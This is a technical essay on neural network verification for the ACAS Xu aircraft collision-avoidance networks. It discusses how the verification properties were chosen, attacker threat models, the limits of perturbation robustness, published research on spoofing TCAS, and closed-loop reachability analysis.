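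Katz and colleagues suggested a compromise that fixes one input, as in local robustness, but compares scores instead of decisions. They tried it at five points of one ACAS Xu network with $\delta = 0.018$. Three points passed with $\epsilon = 0.01$, four with 0.02 and all five with 0.03. The slowest of these proofs took more than ten hours on one machine.

### The ten ACAS Xu properties

The set of properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for Reluplex consists entirely of rules for regions:

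| No. | Situation | Required output | Result with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for clear of conflict at most 1,500 | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| 2 | Same as 1, after a turning advisory | Clear of conflict not the worst | Proved on 1, violated on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, flying towards ownship | Clear of conflict not the best | Proved on 42 |
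| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower | Clear of conflict not the best | Proved on 42 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right the best | Proved on 1 |
| 6 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict the best | Proved on 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Neither strong turn the best | Timed out on 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, after "weak left" | Clear of conflict or weak left the best | Violated on 1 |
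| 9 | Intruder nearby, after "weak right" | Strong left the best | Proved on 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, after "strong left" | Clear of conflict the best | Proved on 1 |

The exact ranges are narrower than these descriptions. In property 5, the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, between 0.2 and 0.4 radians (11 to 23 degrees) to the left. It flies within 0.005 radians (about 0.3 degrees) of the direction opposite to the ownship's. The ownship's speed is 100 to 400 feet per second and the intruder's is 0 to 400.

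Property 9 requires the network to reverse a turn. The previous advisory was "weak right", but an intruder is now 2,000 to 7,000 feet away, 0.14 to 0.4 radians to the right, and flying within 0.01 radians of the opposite direction. Both aircraft are flying at no more than 150 feet per second. The network must advise "strong left". Reluplex took almost 28 hours to prove that the network satisfies this property.

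Choosing which networks a property covers also requires knowing the right advisory. Properties 3 and 4 leave out the three networks for encounters where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute. Katz and colleagues presumably excluded them because no turn may be needed yet, even with an intruder straight ahead.

The properties leave most of the input space unconstrained. Five of them apply to the network for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and $\tau = 0$. Together they cover about 0.07% of the volume of inputs that the network accepts, almost all of it long-range encounters. Property 4 adds no volume because it fixes the relative heading at exactly zero, so its proof does not apply if the intruder's heading differs by even a thousandth of a radian.

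Volume is a crude measure because real encounters are not spread evenly over the input space, and the dangerous ones are concentrated at short range. An adversary, however, can choose an unusual encounter. Unlike the other properties, Property 7 covers every input of one network. Reluplex timed out on it, and Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout to the size of the region and to that particular network. The best tools in the 2025 competition settled all ten properties, but their results still apply only to the regions those properties cover.

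Reluplex tested local robustness at five arbitrary points, using radii of 0.1, 0.075, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.01. Three points were robust at every radius. The other two were robust at 0.025 but had counterexamples at 0.05, so the largest safe radius for each lies between those values. Repeatedly halving that interval would locate it more precisely. Proof time rose steeply with the radius. For one point, Reluplex needed six seconds at 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

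### When the property is wrong

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst of the five advisories when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The property failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested.

Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, so by their account the error was in the property rather than the networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may advise another even when the intruder is far away.

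The explanation is not entirely convincing. A preference for the previous advisory explains why "strong left" might score better than "clear of conflict" after an earlier "strong left". But the property fails only if "clear of conflict" scores worse than every turn, including a strong right turn, and that preference doesn't obviously explain this.

The region may be part of the problem. It doesn't limit the intruder's direction, so it includes a slow intruder straight ahead, which an ownship flying at 1,200 feet per second would reach in about 45 seconds. A turn might be reasonable in that case. The oddly precise distance is probably a round number on the network's rescaled inputs, converted back to feet. If so, nobody chose it for its physical meaning. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* criticizes existing specification languages because they generally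 can't include the rescaling step, so users cannot write properties in meaningful units.

Property 8 also failed, but there the known disagreement with the lookup table gave Katz and colleagues an independent reason to blame the network. A counterexample shows only that a network and a property conflict, so deciding which one to correct requires other knowledge. Most of the 47 violated ACAS Xu problems in the competition results probably come from property 2, so the networks may not be at fault, even though the verifiers were right to report the violations.

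The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls finding the right properties one of the hardest problems in the field and the least discussed. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) says the quality and relevance of the expert-written properties in the verification competitions are unclear. It proposes deriving properties automatically from older algorithms that perform the same task as the network.

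ACAS Xu has such a reference in its lookup table. Requiring a network to match the table everywhere would have ruled out Julian and colleagues' network, which did better than the table on most measures in simulation. It would also have copied any mistakes in the table into the network.

### Rules that nobody can write over pixels

ACAS Xu is an unusually easy case because its five inputs have physical meanings. Many driving networks take a camera image instead. A reasonable rule for such a network is that it must not steer strongly left when the road bends strongly right. Stating this as an input-output property, however, requires a region that contains every image of a road bending strongly right. These images vary with weather, light and traffic, and no list of pixel ranges separates them from all others. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that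 writing such a specification by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the original task.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, encountered this problem with a network that Audi had developed to choose a car's next waypoint. When they allowed every possible image, the verifier always returned counterexamples that experts rejected as unrealistic, such as images without texture. They instead trained a small additional network, a characterizer, to recognise from the original network's late layers whether the road bends right, using images that people had labelled.

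The verifier ignores the earlier layers and searches for values in one late layer that make the characterizer report a right bend while the original network steers left. If no such values exist, no image can produce them. However, many combinations of values never occur in practice, and allowing them all can make a true property impossible to prove. Cheng and colleagues therefore searched only a region enclosing the values that the training images had produced. A monitor in the car must warn whenever the values leave that region, because the proof does not apply outside it.

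With this method, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, as long as the monitor gives no warning and the characterizer is correct. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, they could not train a usable characterizer, and its answers were almost random. They attribute this to late layers discarding information that the network does not need for its output.

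The characterizer's mistakes weaken the guarantee. If it misses a right bend in a fraction $\gamma$ of all images, Cheng and colleagues can claim only a statistical guarantee with probability $1 - \gamma$. That may be enough against ordinary variation, but an adversary who can alter the image would look for one that the characterizer misses, and the proof does not cover those images.

Later proposals put the learned part elsewhere but have a similar problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trains a separate network to recognise stop signs directly from the image. The rule is then simply that the controller must brake whenever this network recognises a stop sign. The paper suggests that regulators could supply the recognition network as a common reference. But if a sticker prevents that network from recognising the sign, the proof no longer covers the image.

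*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) states its rules over a latent space, a small set of learned variables that represent an image. One rule is that the controller must turn right whenever the image indicates a right turn. There are few enough variables that specifying an interval for each is practical. A proof of this rule is useful only insofar as the intervals correspond to images of right turns, and an adversary who changes individual pixels may create an image outside them.

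### Specifications that use the hidden units

These methods use learned variables, but a person still decides what counts as a right bend or a stop sign. Other researchers have tried to obtain the specification from the hidden units, which tests the opacity argument more directly.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, record which ReLUs are on (positive output) and which are off (zero). A pattern $\sigma$ fixes the state of some units and leaves the rest free. If every input that follows the pattern gives an output with property $P$, the pattern serves as a precondition:

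$$\sigma(x) \;\Rightarrow\; P(f(x)).$$

In their small example, one unit is on when $x_1 > x_2$ and another is off when $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. The network chooses class 1 for every input that produces both states. A pattern like this one, which fixes a unit along with all the units that feed into it, describes a convex region of the input space. People can inspect that region if the network has few inputs. A pattern at a single later layer can combine many such regions.

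For one ACAS Xu network, the patterns that go with each advisory were learned from 384,221 inputs with known advisories. One pattern in the fifth hidden layer, for "clear of conflict", fitted 109,417 of these inputs. As first learned, this pattern did not guarantee the advisory, and the proof succeeded only after the pattern was tightened so that it constrained 48 of the layer's 50 units. The proof does not cover inputs that fit the original pattern but not the stricter one.

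Such patterns can speed up the proof of an ordinary input-output property. The verifier first proves that every input in the region produces the pattern, and then that the pattern produces the required advisory. Gopinath and colleagues used this method to prove that the network always advises "clear of conflict" for a distant and much slower intruder, and the proof took 7 minutes instead of 31.

On the large region of property 6, the pattern fitted only 5,276 of the 7,618 known inputs, so the remainder had to be checked separately. With many checks running in parallel, each finished within 2 hours and 10 minutes, while a direct proof had timed out after 12 hours. The hidden units served as an intermediate step in the proof, and the property did not change.

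The patterns also revealed new rules. For example, when the intruder is at a certain distance and angle, the network advises "clear of conflict" regardless of either aircraft's speed. Domain experts were able to confirm that this rule was valid because Gopinath and colleagues had translated the pattern back into distances and angles. No expert could have judged whether a particular hidden unit should be on.

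A pattern describes what the network does, whether or not the network is right. Gopinath and colleagues showed this with a network that reads handwritten digits. They started from an image of a 1 that the network had read as a 2, and extracted a pattern and a range of similar images that the network misreads in the same way. Such patterns are useful for finding faults, but a proof about a pattern is no evidence that the output is correct.

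Geng and colleagues go further and propose patterns as the specification itself. They argue that local robustness covers too little. The largest radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, but for each digit, even the two most similar images in their data differ by clearly more than that in some pixel. Proofs around the training images therefore covered none of the test images.

Their alternative uses the pattern of units that are nearly always on, or nearly always off, for a given digit, with a threshold defining "nearly always". With a threshold of 99%, the pattern for the digit 1 fitted 959 of its 1,135 test images (84%) and no images of other digits. An existing verifier, Marabou, proved that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a 1, however far the input is from any training image. With a threshold of 100%, the pattern fixed fewer units and fitted 1,124 of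 the images, but it also fitted eight images of other digits, and Marabou found counterexamples.

The 84% figure is the highest of the ten digits. At the same threshold, the patterns for the other nine fitted between 71% and 82% of their own test images, and each also fitted one to four images of a different digit. Combining patterns with an ordinary radius extended the proofs further. Geng and colleagues tested this on seven images with known counterexamples within a radius of 0.05. They proved six of the images robust at a radius of 0.3, considering only altered images that still followed the pattern.

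That last condition matters a great deal against an adversary. An interval such as "speed up to 500 mph" describes what an attacker can do, but a pattern describes how the network reacts, and an attacker need not choose an input that produces it. In Geng and colleagues' illustration, the adversarial image does not follow the pattern for the digit it resembles, so the specification excludes the attack that causes the misreading.

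The proof becomes useful again if the system checks the pattern on every run and switches to a backup whenever the pattern doesn't hold. But then even for the digit 1, about 16% of genuine images would trigger the backup, and an aircraft would need a backup that is reliable in those cases. The patterns are also specific to one set of weights, so retraining the network means finding new ones. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns that fix as few units as possible, which enlarges the region each pattern covers but does not restrict the attacker to that region.

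Newer work tries to give the internal states a human meaning. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) proposes searching for inputs that violate concept-based properties. A concept in this research is something like "red" or "octagonal" that a small classifier can detect in the hidden layers. A rule might require that when a network recognises a stop sign, its hidden layers also represent red. This comes closest to the internal specification that the opacity argument rules out, because a person can say what the hidden layers should represent. But the classifier may detect the concept wrongly, as Cheng and colleagues' characterizers did, and a search for violations cannot prove that none exist. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still uses the usual definition of a specification, which is one condition on the input and one on the output.

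## Which inputs a real adversary can cause

A proof over an input region protects an aircraft from attackers only if the region contains every input an attacker can cause. Checking this requires knowledge of aircraft, sensors and radio links, which isn't in the network's weights. A property that suits one attacker can be wrong for another, because attackers can change the inputs in different ways. A hostile pilot can change the encounter itself, while someone with a radio transmitter can change what the ownship measures without changing the encounter.

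### Acting in the world and falsifying measurements

When the intruder's pilot picks the speed and angle of approach, the network's input is true and the best advisory changes with it. The property that fits is a rule for a region. Writing $s$ for the true state, $S$ for the states the pilot can bring about and $Y(s)$ for the acceptable outputs in state $s$, the rule is

$$f(s) \in Y(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in S.$$

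An attacker who falsifies measurements leaves $s$ alone and adds an error $e$ from a set $E$ of achievable errors. The requirement becomes

$$f(s + e) \in Y(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in S \text{ and } e \in E.$$

The acceptable outputs still depend on $s$, but the network receives only $s + e$. Many true states could produce the same reading, so the output has to be acceptable for all of them.

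Property 3 of the ACAS Xu set rules out "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and head-on. It fits the hostile-pilot threat model because every point in the property's input region describes an encounter that could happen, and the rule is right for each one.

Property 5 illustrates the falsifier. It requires "strong right" when a nearby intruder is 0.2 to 0.4 radians to the left. If an attacker can shift the measured bearing by up to 0.1 radians either way, an intruder at 0.2 may appear at 0.1 and one at 0.4 may appear at 0.5. The network must therefore advise "strong right" for every reading from 0.1 to 0.5. Only the input region changes, growing by 0.1 radians at each end, so an ordinary verifier can check the new property.

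With larger errors, no network can succeed. For example, a mirrored rule might require "strong left" for an intruder 0.2 to 0.4 radians to the right. An attacker who can shift the bearing by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) can then make an intruder on the left and one on the right produce the same reading, and neither turn suits both. Retraining would not help, so the aircraft needs a better sensor or a manoeuvre, such as a climb, that works in either case.

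Widening the region requires knowing which outputs are acceptable. Where nobody knows, local robustness is a reasonable substitute. The true state lies within the possible error of the reading, so if the decision is the same throughout that neighbourhood, an attacker cannot change it by falsifying the measurement. The advisory may still be wrong for other reasons. Against the hostile pilot, robustness would be the wrong requirement because it penalises the network for responding to a real change.

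### Where the bounds come from

An attacker who acts in the physical world is limited by what aircraft can do. The manufacturer knows the speed range of its own aircraft, but the intruder could be almost anything, so its speed interval should run from zero, for a hovering aircraft, to the speed of the fastest aircraft that might appear. The ACAS Xu networks accept ownship speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second, intruder speeds of 0 to 1,200 feet per second and distances up to 60,760 feet. The published network files list these limits so that the surrounding software can keep every input inside them. If the software clips inputs to these limits, no attacker can give the network an input outside them, but a clipped input no longer matches the true state.

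Most of the ten properties use much narrower limits, and some of those clearly did not come from aircraft performance. Property 1 has the same limits as property 2, including the odd distance of 55,947.691 feet. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a verification platform, gives them in the networks' scaled units, where the distance and both speeds are round numbers (0.6 for the distance, 0.45 for the ownship's speed and −0.45 for the intruder's). The ownship's minimum speed works out at about 780 miles per hour, which is faster than sound at sea level and faster than all but a few unmanned aircraft can fly.

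Property 3 has the same problem because it assumes an ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second, about 670 miles per hour. A drone with a top speed of 300 feet per second never meets that assumption, so the proof covers none of its head-on encounters.

The distance in property 3, 1,500 to 1,800 feet, is also hard to justify as a limit on an attacker. The two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet within a second. In that time a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the ownship sideways by at most

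$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, v\, \omega\, t^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times 980 \times 0.052 \times 0.93^2 \approx 22 \text{ feet.}$$

At that speed, the ownship would have to turn for about 4.4 seconds to move 500 feet sideways, the horizontal distance that defines a near mid-air collision. It would have to start turning when the intruder was roughly 8,600 feet away. A region meant to cover a hostile pilot should extend at least that far, because an advisory given at that distance can still make a difference. The existing proof is a sensible test of the network, but it covers ranges so short that the attack has mostly succeeded by then.

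How far an attacker can falsify measurements depends on the sensors and on the checks the aircraft applies to them. Ordinary sensor error has a specification, though often a statistical one with no hard maximum. Forged readings are limited instead by the checks that would catch them, so without a check there may be no useful bound. Suppose the ownship compares each position that an intruder broadcasts with its own radar and rejects any that differ by more than 500 feet. An accepted false position can then be wrong by up to 500 feet plus the radar's own error, and that sum is the bound to use, however powerful the attacker's transmitter.

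### A robustness radius in feet and degrees

Katz and colleagues give no units for the radii in their local robustness tests. The radii make sense only for the scaled inputs, because a single radius cannot sensibly apply to both distances in feet and angles in radians.

The published network files contain the constants for converting them. The software subtracts a mean from each input and divides by a range:

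$$\text{scaled input} = \frac{\text{physical input} - \text{mean}}{\text{range}}.$$

The mean cancels when two inputs are compared, so a scaled radius times the range gives the physical radius:

| Input | Range | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.025 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60,261 ft | 603 ft | 1,507 ft | 3,013 ft | 6,026 ft |
| Bearing and relative heading | $2\pi$ rad | 3.6° | 9° | 18° | 36° |
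| Ownship speed | 1,100 ft/s | 11 ft/s | 27.5 ft/s | 55 ft/s | 110 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | 1,200 ft/s | 12 ft/s | 30 ft/s | 60 ft/s | 120 ft/s |

All five test points were robust at 0.025, so at those points the advisory stays the same even if the distance is wrong by 1,500 feet, both angles by 9 degrees and both speeds by nearly 30 feet per second, all at once.

The failures look less alarming when converted to physical units. The counterexamples that Reluplex found at a radius of 0.05 may need a bearing error of more than 9 degrees or a distance error of more than 1,500 feet. Whether any attacker could cause such an error depends on the sensor, so it can't be determined from the word "robust" and the radius alone.

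Even in scaled units, a single radius for all five inputs can allow much larger errors than a sensor would produce. Suppose a radar measures distance to within 100 feet, angles to within 5 degrees and speeds to within 10 feet per second. These figures are invented, but the pattern is common because distance is often easier to measure than direction. In scaled units, the errors are 0.0017 for distance, 0.0139 for the angles and about 0.009 for the speeds. A single radius has to be 0.0139 to cover the angles, which allows a distance error of 837 feet, about eight times the radar's maximum. Using a separate interval for each input avoids this.

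The same radius is also a larger relative error at short distances. An error of up to 1,507 feet is at most about 3% of a distance of 50,000 feet, but it could change a distance of 1,600 feet to anything from about 90 to 3,100 feet. A radius that grows with distance would often fit better.

Mistakes in converting between physical and scaled inputs can invalidate a proof without anyone noticing. Vehicle, a language for specifying neural networks, lets users write properties in physical units, and its tutorial calls the difference between physical and scaled inputs the "embedding gap". The tutorial's ACAS Xu example divides the ownship's speed by 1,200, whereas the published files divide by 1,100. The example reports a counterexample to property 3 at an ownship speed of 980, but if the tutorial's network is the published one, the scaled value the network received corresponds to 952.5 feet per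 second, which is outside the property's region. The example's comments also give distance in metres and speed in metres per second, although Katz and colleagues specify feet, and 980 metres per second is almost three times the speed of sound.

The tutorial's counterexample would not show a fault anyway, because it concerns one of the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out of property 3.

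### Regions that are too large or too small

A box lets each input vary independently, but the changes an attacker can make to different inputs are often linked. For example, an attacker might be able to falsify the position of an intruder 2,000 feet straight ahead by up to 500 feet in any horizontal direction. The possible false positions fill a circle. The network receives position as a distance and a bearing, and the smallest box around that circle in those inputs allows distances of 1,500 to 2,500 feet and bearings up to 14.5 degrees to either side. One corner of the box combines 2,500 feet with 14.5 degrees, which is about 750 feet from the true position, so this attacker could not cause a counterexample that the verifier finds there.

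The bearing limit also depends on distance. At 50,000 feet, the same 500-foot sideways shift changes the bearing by only 0.6 degrees. A single box for all distances would have to allow 14.5 degrees everywhere, or more if the intruder comes closer than 2,000 feet. Engineers can reduce such false alarms by splitting the region into smaller boxes and discarding those no attacker can reach. They can also add constraints that link the inputs. Reluplex works with linear inequalities, so it can handle a polygon drawn around the circle, but not the circle itself.

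Property 2 may contain another kind of impossible input combination. Its region includes cases where the previous advisory was a turn, even though the intruder is ten miles behind the ownship and falling further back by more than 1,000 feet every second. It is hard to see why the system would have been advising a turn then. Whether the network could have done so depends on its earlier decisions, so it can't be determined from a single evaluation.

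A region that is too small does more harm, because the verifier still reports a proof and gives no sign that encounters are missing. Property 3, for example, requires the intruder's relative heading to be at least 3.10 radians, where headings run from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. An intruder flying exactly towards the ownship has a heading of $\pi$. A one-degree turn one way changes the heading to 3.124, which is inside the region, but a one-degree turn the other way changes it to −3.124, which is outside. The proof therefore covers only one side of "straight at the ownship", which is easy to overlook. The omitted encounters are mirror images of the covered ones, but a trained network does not necessarily treat mirror images alike.

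The jump also complicates robustness checks. A tiny measurement error can change a heading from 3.141 to −3.141, almost the whole width of the input range, so a small norm ball around the first value does not contain the second. To cover an error that crosses the jump, engineers have to check a region on each side and compare the decisions between the two.

The network may have had no training examples at very short distances. The distance range in the network files, 60,261 feet, is 499 less than the maximum of 60,760, which suggests that the training data began at 499 feet. Property 5 covers 250 to 400 feet. A real intruder reaches 300 feet only after flying through all the greater distances, where the ownship should already have turned, but a forged one can first appear at 300 feet. An engineer who considers only hostile pilots might give these short distances little attention, but they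 need attention if an adversary can forge inputs.

It seems wiser to start with an input region that is too large than with one that is too small. If the region is too large, the engineer can examine any counterexample that verification finds. If that combination of inputs turns out to be impossible, the engineer can exclude it and record why. If the region is too small, verification never checks the missing inputs, so the engineer can't see the error in the results.

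### The case against small perturbations

The most forceful criticism of badly chosen input regions comes from research on images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked at well over fifty papers on defences against adversarial examples. Nearly all of them assumed the same attacker, who receives a random image and may change it only within a small norm ball. Gilmer and his co-authors could not find a real system for which these were the right rules. They describe five sets of inputs that an attacker might be free to choose from, and look for a real example of each:

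| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with a change that no person could detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input to a person | A disguise that gets past a face recognition camera while guards watch |
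| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Some attackers may prefer a subtle change to an image but don't need one. Someone who pirates a boxing match can crop the picture or add a wide border, because the viewers don't mind. Spammers often have no original image to change, so they draw a new one.

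The best-known motivating example is an altered stop sign that a self-driving car fails to recognise. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Neither attack requires knowledge of machine learning, and both work in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some people wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A car has to cope with all of these cases anyway, and a proof about tiny changes to a sign's pixels doesn't help it do so.

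"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the network will misread an ordinary input. Several of the defences it reviews made the network worse on ordinary images, which makes this attack more likely to succeed. Making a controller's network more robust carries the same risk if the change worsens its decisions on ordinary inputs.

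Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with the others' suggestion that a network that errs over a larger volume of inputs should be easier to attack. He replied that volume matters much less than whether an attacker can easily find the errors and repeat them. A simple gradient attack almost always finds an error in an undefended network, although the inputs it produces occupy no volume. His view seems more useful for verification, because a proof is meant to hold against an attacker who searches for errors.

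The criticism applies fully to controllers that take camera images. If a proof shows that no pixel change below some limit alters the steering, it covers electronic noise in the camera but not snow, a dirty lens, a covered sign or a poster at the roadside. Nobody can derive a pixel limit from what an attacker can do in the scene, because the attacker changes objects and light, and one small object may completely change a few hundred pixels.

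The criticism applies less to intervals on physical quantities. An engineer can derive them from an aircraft's speed or a radar's error, without judging what a person would notice, and small errors in a measured bearing are realistic even without an attacker. But intervals have this advantage only if someone has derived them that way. A radius of 0.025 on all five ACAS Xu inputs is no more connected to an attacker than a pixel radius is, and the same is true of the round numbers in property 1.

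### Regions for images

Several alternatives describe changes to the scene instead of changes to pixels. The simplest use a few parameters. For example, if every pixel of an image $x_0$ becomes brighter by the same amount $b$, the possible images are $x_0 + b\,\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is an image of ones. These images form a line segment, and $b$ is the only free parameter however many pixels there are. A verifier can handle this by adding a linear layer in front of the network that turns $b$ into an image, then checking the network over an interval of $b$.

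A sideways shift works in much the same way. If $x_1$ is $x_0$ moved by one pixel, linear interpolation gives the images in between as $(1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$ for $t$ from 0 to 1. People barely notice such a shift, but Gilmer and colleagues observe that for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms. Rotation, fog and moving shadows are harder because the pixels depend nonlinearly on the parameters, so the verifier must also bound that dependence.

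A pixel box can include inputs that a real adversary can't cause and exclude some that it can. A box that allows each pixel to change by up to 20% of full brightness includes a uniform brightening of 20%, but it also includes every speckled pattern of that strength, and a verifier will often find a counterexample among those patterns. The same box excludes a black sticker on a white sign, because the sticker changes some pixels by more than 20%. A region defined by a few meaningful parameters can exclude the speckled patterns and include larger changes.

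More ambitious methods train a generative network $G$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image of a scene. The verifier then checks $f(G(z))$ for every $z$ in a box, so the proof covers only images that $G$ can produce. This avoids the textureless images that Cheng and colleagues' verifier repeatedly returned for Audi's driving network, but it probably also excludes images of a sign with a sticker if $G$'s training images included none.

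A guarantee about one kind of change may give little protection against another, as an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues shows. They tested what was then the best defence for a network that reads handwritten digits. Its designers had trained the network to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had yet broken it within those limits. Gilmer and colleagues instead let the attacker change the background in any way, as long as the digit stayed readable. They defined the background as all pixels more than two steps away from any bright pixel. The network withstood none of these attacks.

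A second attack drew a line across the image at a random position and angle. It did not use the network's weights or training data, and it took a median of six attempts to cause a mistake.

Enlarging the pixel radius would not have fixed this. The altered images were so far from the originals that a norm ball containing them would also contain images of other digits, which a network should not classify the same way. The experiment used digits and a defence from 2018, so its numbers don't apply to a modern driving network. The same problem would still arise there, because a ball large enough to include a sticker also includes scenes that require different steering.

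### Interference with real collision avoidance systems

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding realistic attacks on airborne collision avoidance systems*, studied whether an attacker on the ground could trigger false alarms from a distance. They derived the attacker's limits from technical standards and then simulated encounters, mainly with ACAS X. The attacker triggered an alert in 44% of cases, and in 79% when the aircraft was at lower altitudes. On average, a successful attack moved the aircraft 590 feet from its altitude. These results depend on how well the simulation matches real radio conditions.

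Two years later, in *On a Collision Course*, Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) demonstrated wireless attacks on TCAS. They note that Europe and the United States require TCAS on practically every aircraft above 5,700 kg or with more than 19 passenger seats. According to the 9colonne news report *Possible cyberattacks on airliners*, the researchers used certified equipment identical to that on civilian aircraft, and they both generated false collision alarms and disabled critical functions.

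In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA acknowledged the vulnerabilities in a bulletin, but said that researchers had shown them only in a laboratory. The accompanying entry in the public vulnerability database, *CVE-2024-9310* (2025), describes false position signals that make non-existent aircraft appear on displays and may trigger unwanted advisories. It classifies the weakness as reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision, and gives it a severity of 6 out of 10.

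*Unknown Target*, a later paper by Longo, Ratto and colleagues, disputes the official assessment. It presents evidence from public flight and communications data that somebody has already attacked TCAS on aircraft in flight, and it rejects the claim that no mitigation is available. 9colonne's report concerns suspicious alerts on ten aircraft over Washington. Recorded data can show that the alerts were abnormal and that a deliberate attack would explain them. Ruling out faulty equipment from such data alone is harder, so the case for an actual attack is serious but not proven.

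These attacks resemble the knocked-over stop sign more than an adversarial example, because they can succeed even when the collision avoidance logic works correctly. The logic receives a convincing false report of an aircraft on a collision course and responds as it should. A verified network would respond the same way, and its proof would still be valid.

Better training can't prevent this because the attack relies on falsified measurements. The same reading could come from a real intruder or from no aircraft at all. Ignoring a real intruder could be fatal, while an unnecessary turn is usually only a nuisance, so the best output is to turn whenever the ownship can't tell the two cases apart. An attacker can therefore force needless manoeuvres. Protection has to come from the surveillance equipment, for example from a second sensor that doesn't detect the false intruder.

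False satellite navigation signals are a more common problem. Since about 2023, airline crews have often reported them near conflict zones, including the eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea and the Baltic. Some receivers have shown aircraft at airports many miles away. The effect on collision avoidance depends on how the ownship locates the intruder. Radar measures the distance directly, so false signals don't affect it. If the ownship instead subtracts its own satellite-derived position from the one the intruder broadcasts, and a false signal shifts both by the same amount, the difference is still correct. But if the false signal gives both receivers the same position, the calculated distance is zero whatever the true distance is. The error can then be as large as the networks' 60,000-foot range, and no robustness radius would cover it.

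## From single decisions to the whole control loop

A network can satisfy a rule at every decision and still let two aircraft collide. Property 3 of the Reluplex set, for example, forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and head-on. Suppose a network advises strong left for one second, strong right for two, strong left for one, and repeats the pattern. Every advisory satisfies the rule, but the ownship's heading swings only 3 degrees to either side, so it keeps flying almost straight at the intruder.

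The rule misses this because it takes each input as given. In flight, every advisory turns the ownship, which changes the distance and angles that the network receives a second later. The advisory also determines which of the 45 networks runs next. An open-loop property covers only one evaluation, so a network may satisfy it and still reverse the turns it advises or advise them too late.

A closed-loop property covers the network and the plant together over time. For ACAS Xu, it might require that two aircraft starting more than 60,760 feet apart never come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude.

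### Reachable and invariant sets

Let $s_t$ be the state of the plant at decision $t$, and let $p$ be the plant's law of motion over one control period. Then

$$s_{t+1} = p(s_t,\, f(s_t),\, d_t), \qquad d_t \in D,$$

where $d_t$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, from a bounded set $D$. If the system can start anywhere in $R_0$, the reachable sets that follow are

$$R_{t+1} = \{\, p(s, f(s), d) : s \in R_t,\ d \in D \,\}.$$

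If none of the sets up to $R_T$ contains a collision, the system is safe for $T$ steps, but it may still fail at step $T+1$.

Safety for unlimited time requires an invariant set, which is a set $I$ that the system cannot leave:

$$p(s, f(s), d) \in I \quad \text{for every } s \in I \text{ and } d \in D.$$

If $I$ contains every starting state and no collision states, the system never reaches a collision at any decision time. A verifier has to check only one step, because the same argument applies at every later step. Finding $I$ is the hard part. The set of all states without a collision is usually not invariant, since two aircraft 600 feet apart and closing at 1,900 feet per second have not collided but soon will.

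Control engineers often look for invariant sets with a Lyapunov function $V$, which gives each state a number that is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. If $V$ never rises from one step to the next, the states with $V \le \rho$ form an invariant set for any limit $\rho$. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, join the controller, the plant and $V$ into one large function, so that α,β-CROWN can check this condition like any other input-output property. The verifier accepts only boxes as input regions, and requiring $V$ to fall everywhere in a box is often too strict. They therefore require only that each state in the box either has $V > \rho$ or moves to a state with a lower $V$.

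### How forward bounds grow

Forward reachability computes the sets $R_1, R_2, \dots$ in order. The verifier starts with a box around the initial states and bounds the commands that the network can give there. It then bounds where the plant can go under those commands, draws a new box around the result, and repeats. The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so each box also contains states that the system cannot reach. The next step must also include everything that could follow from those states.

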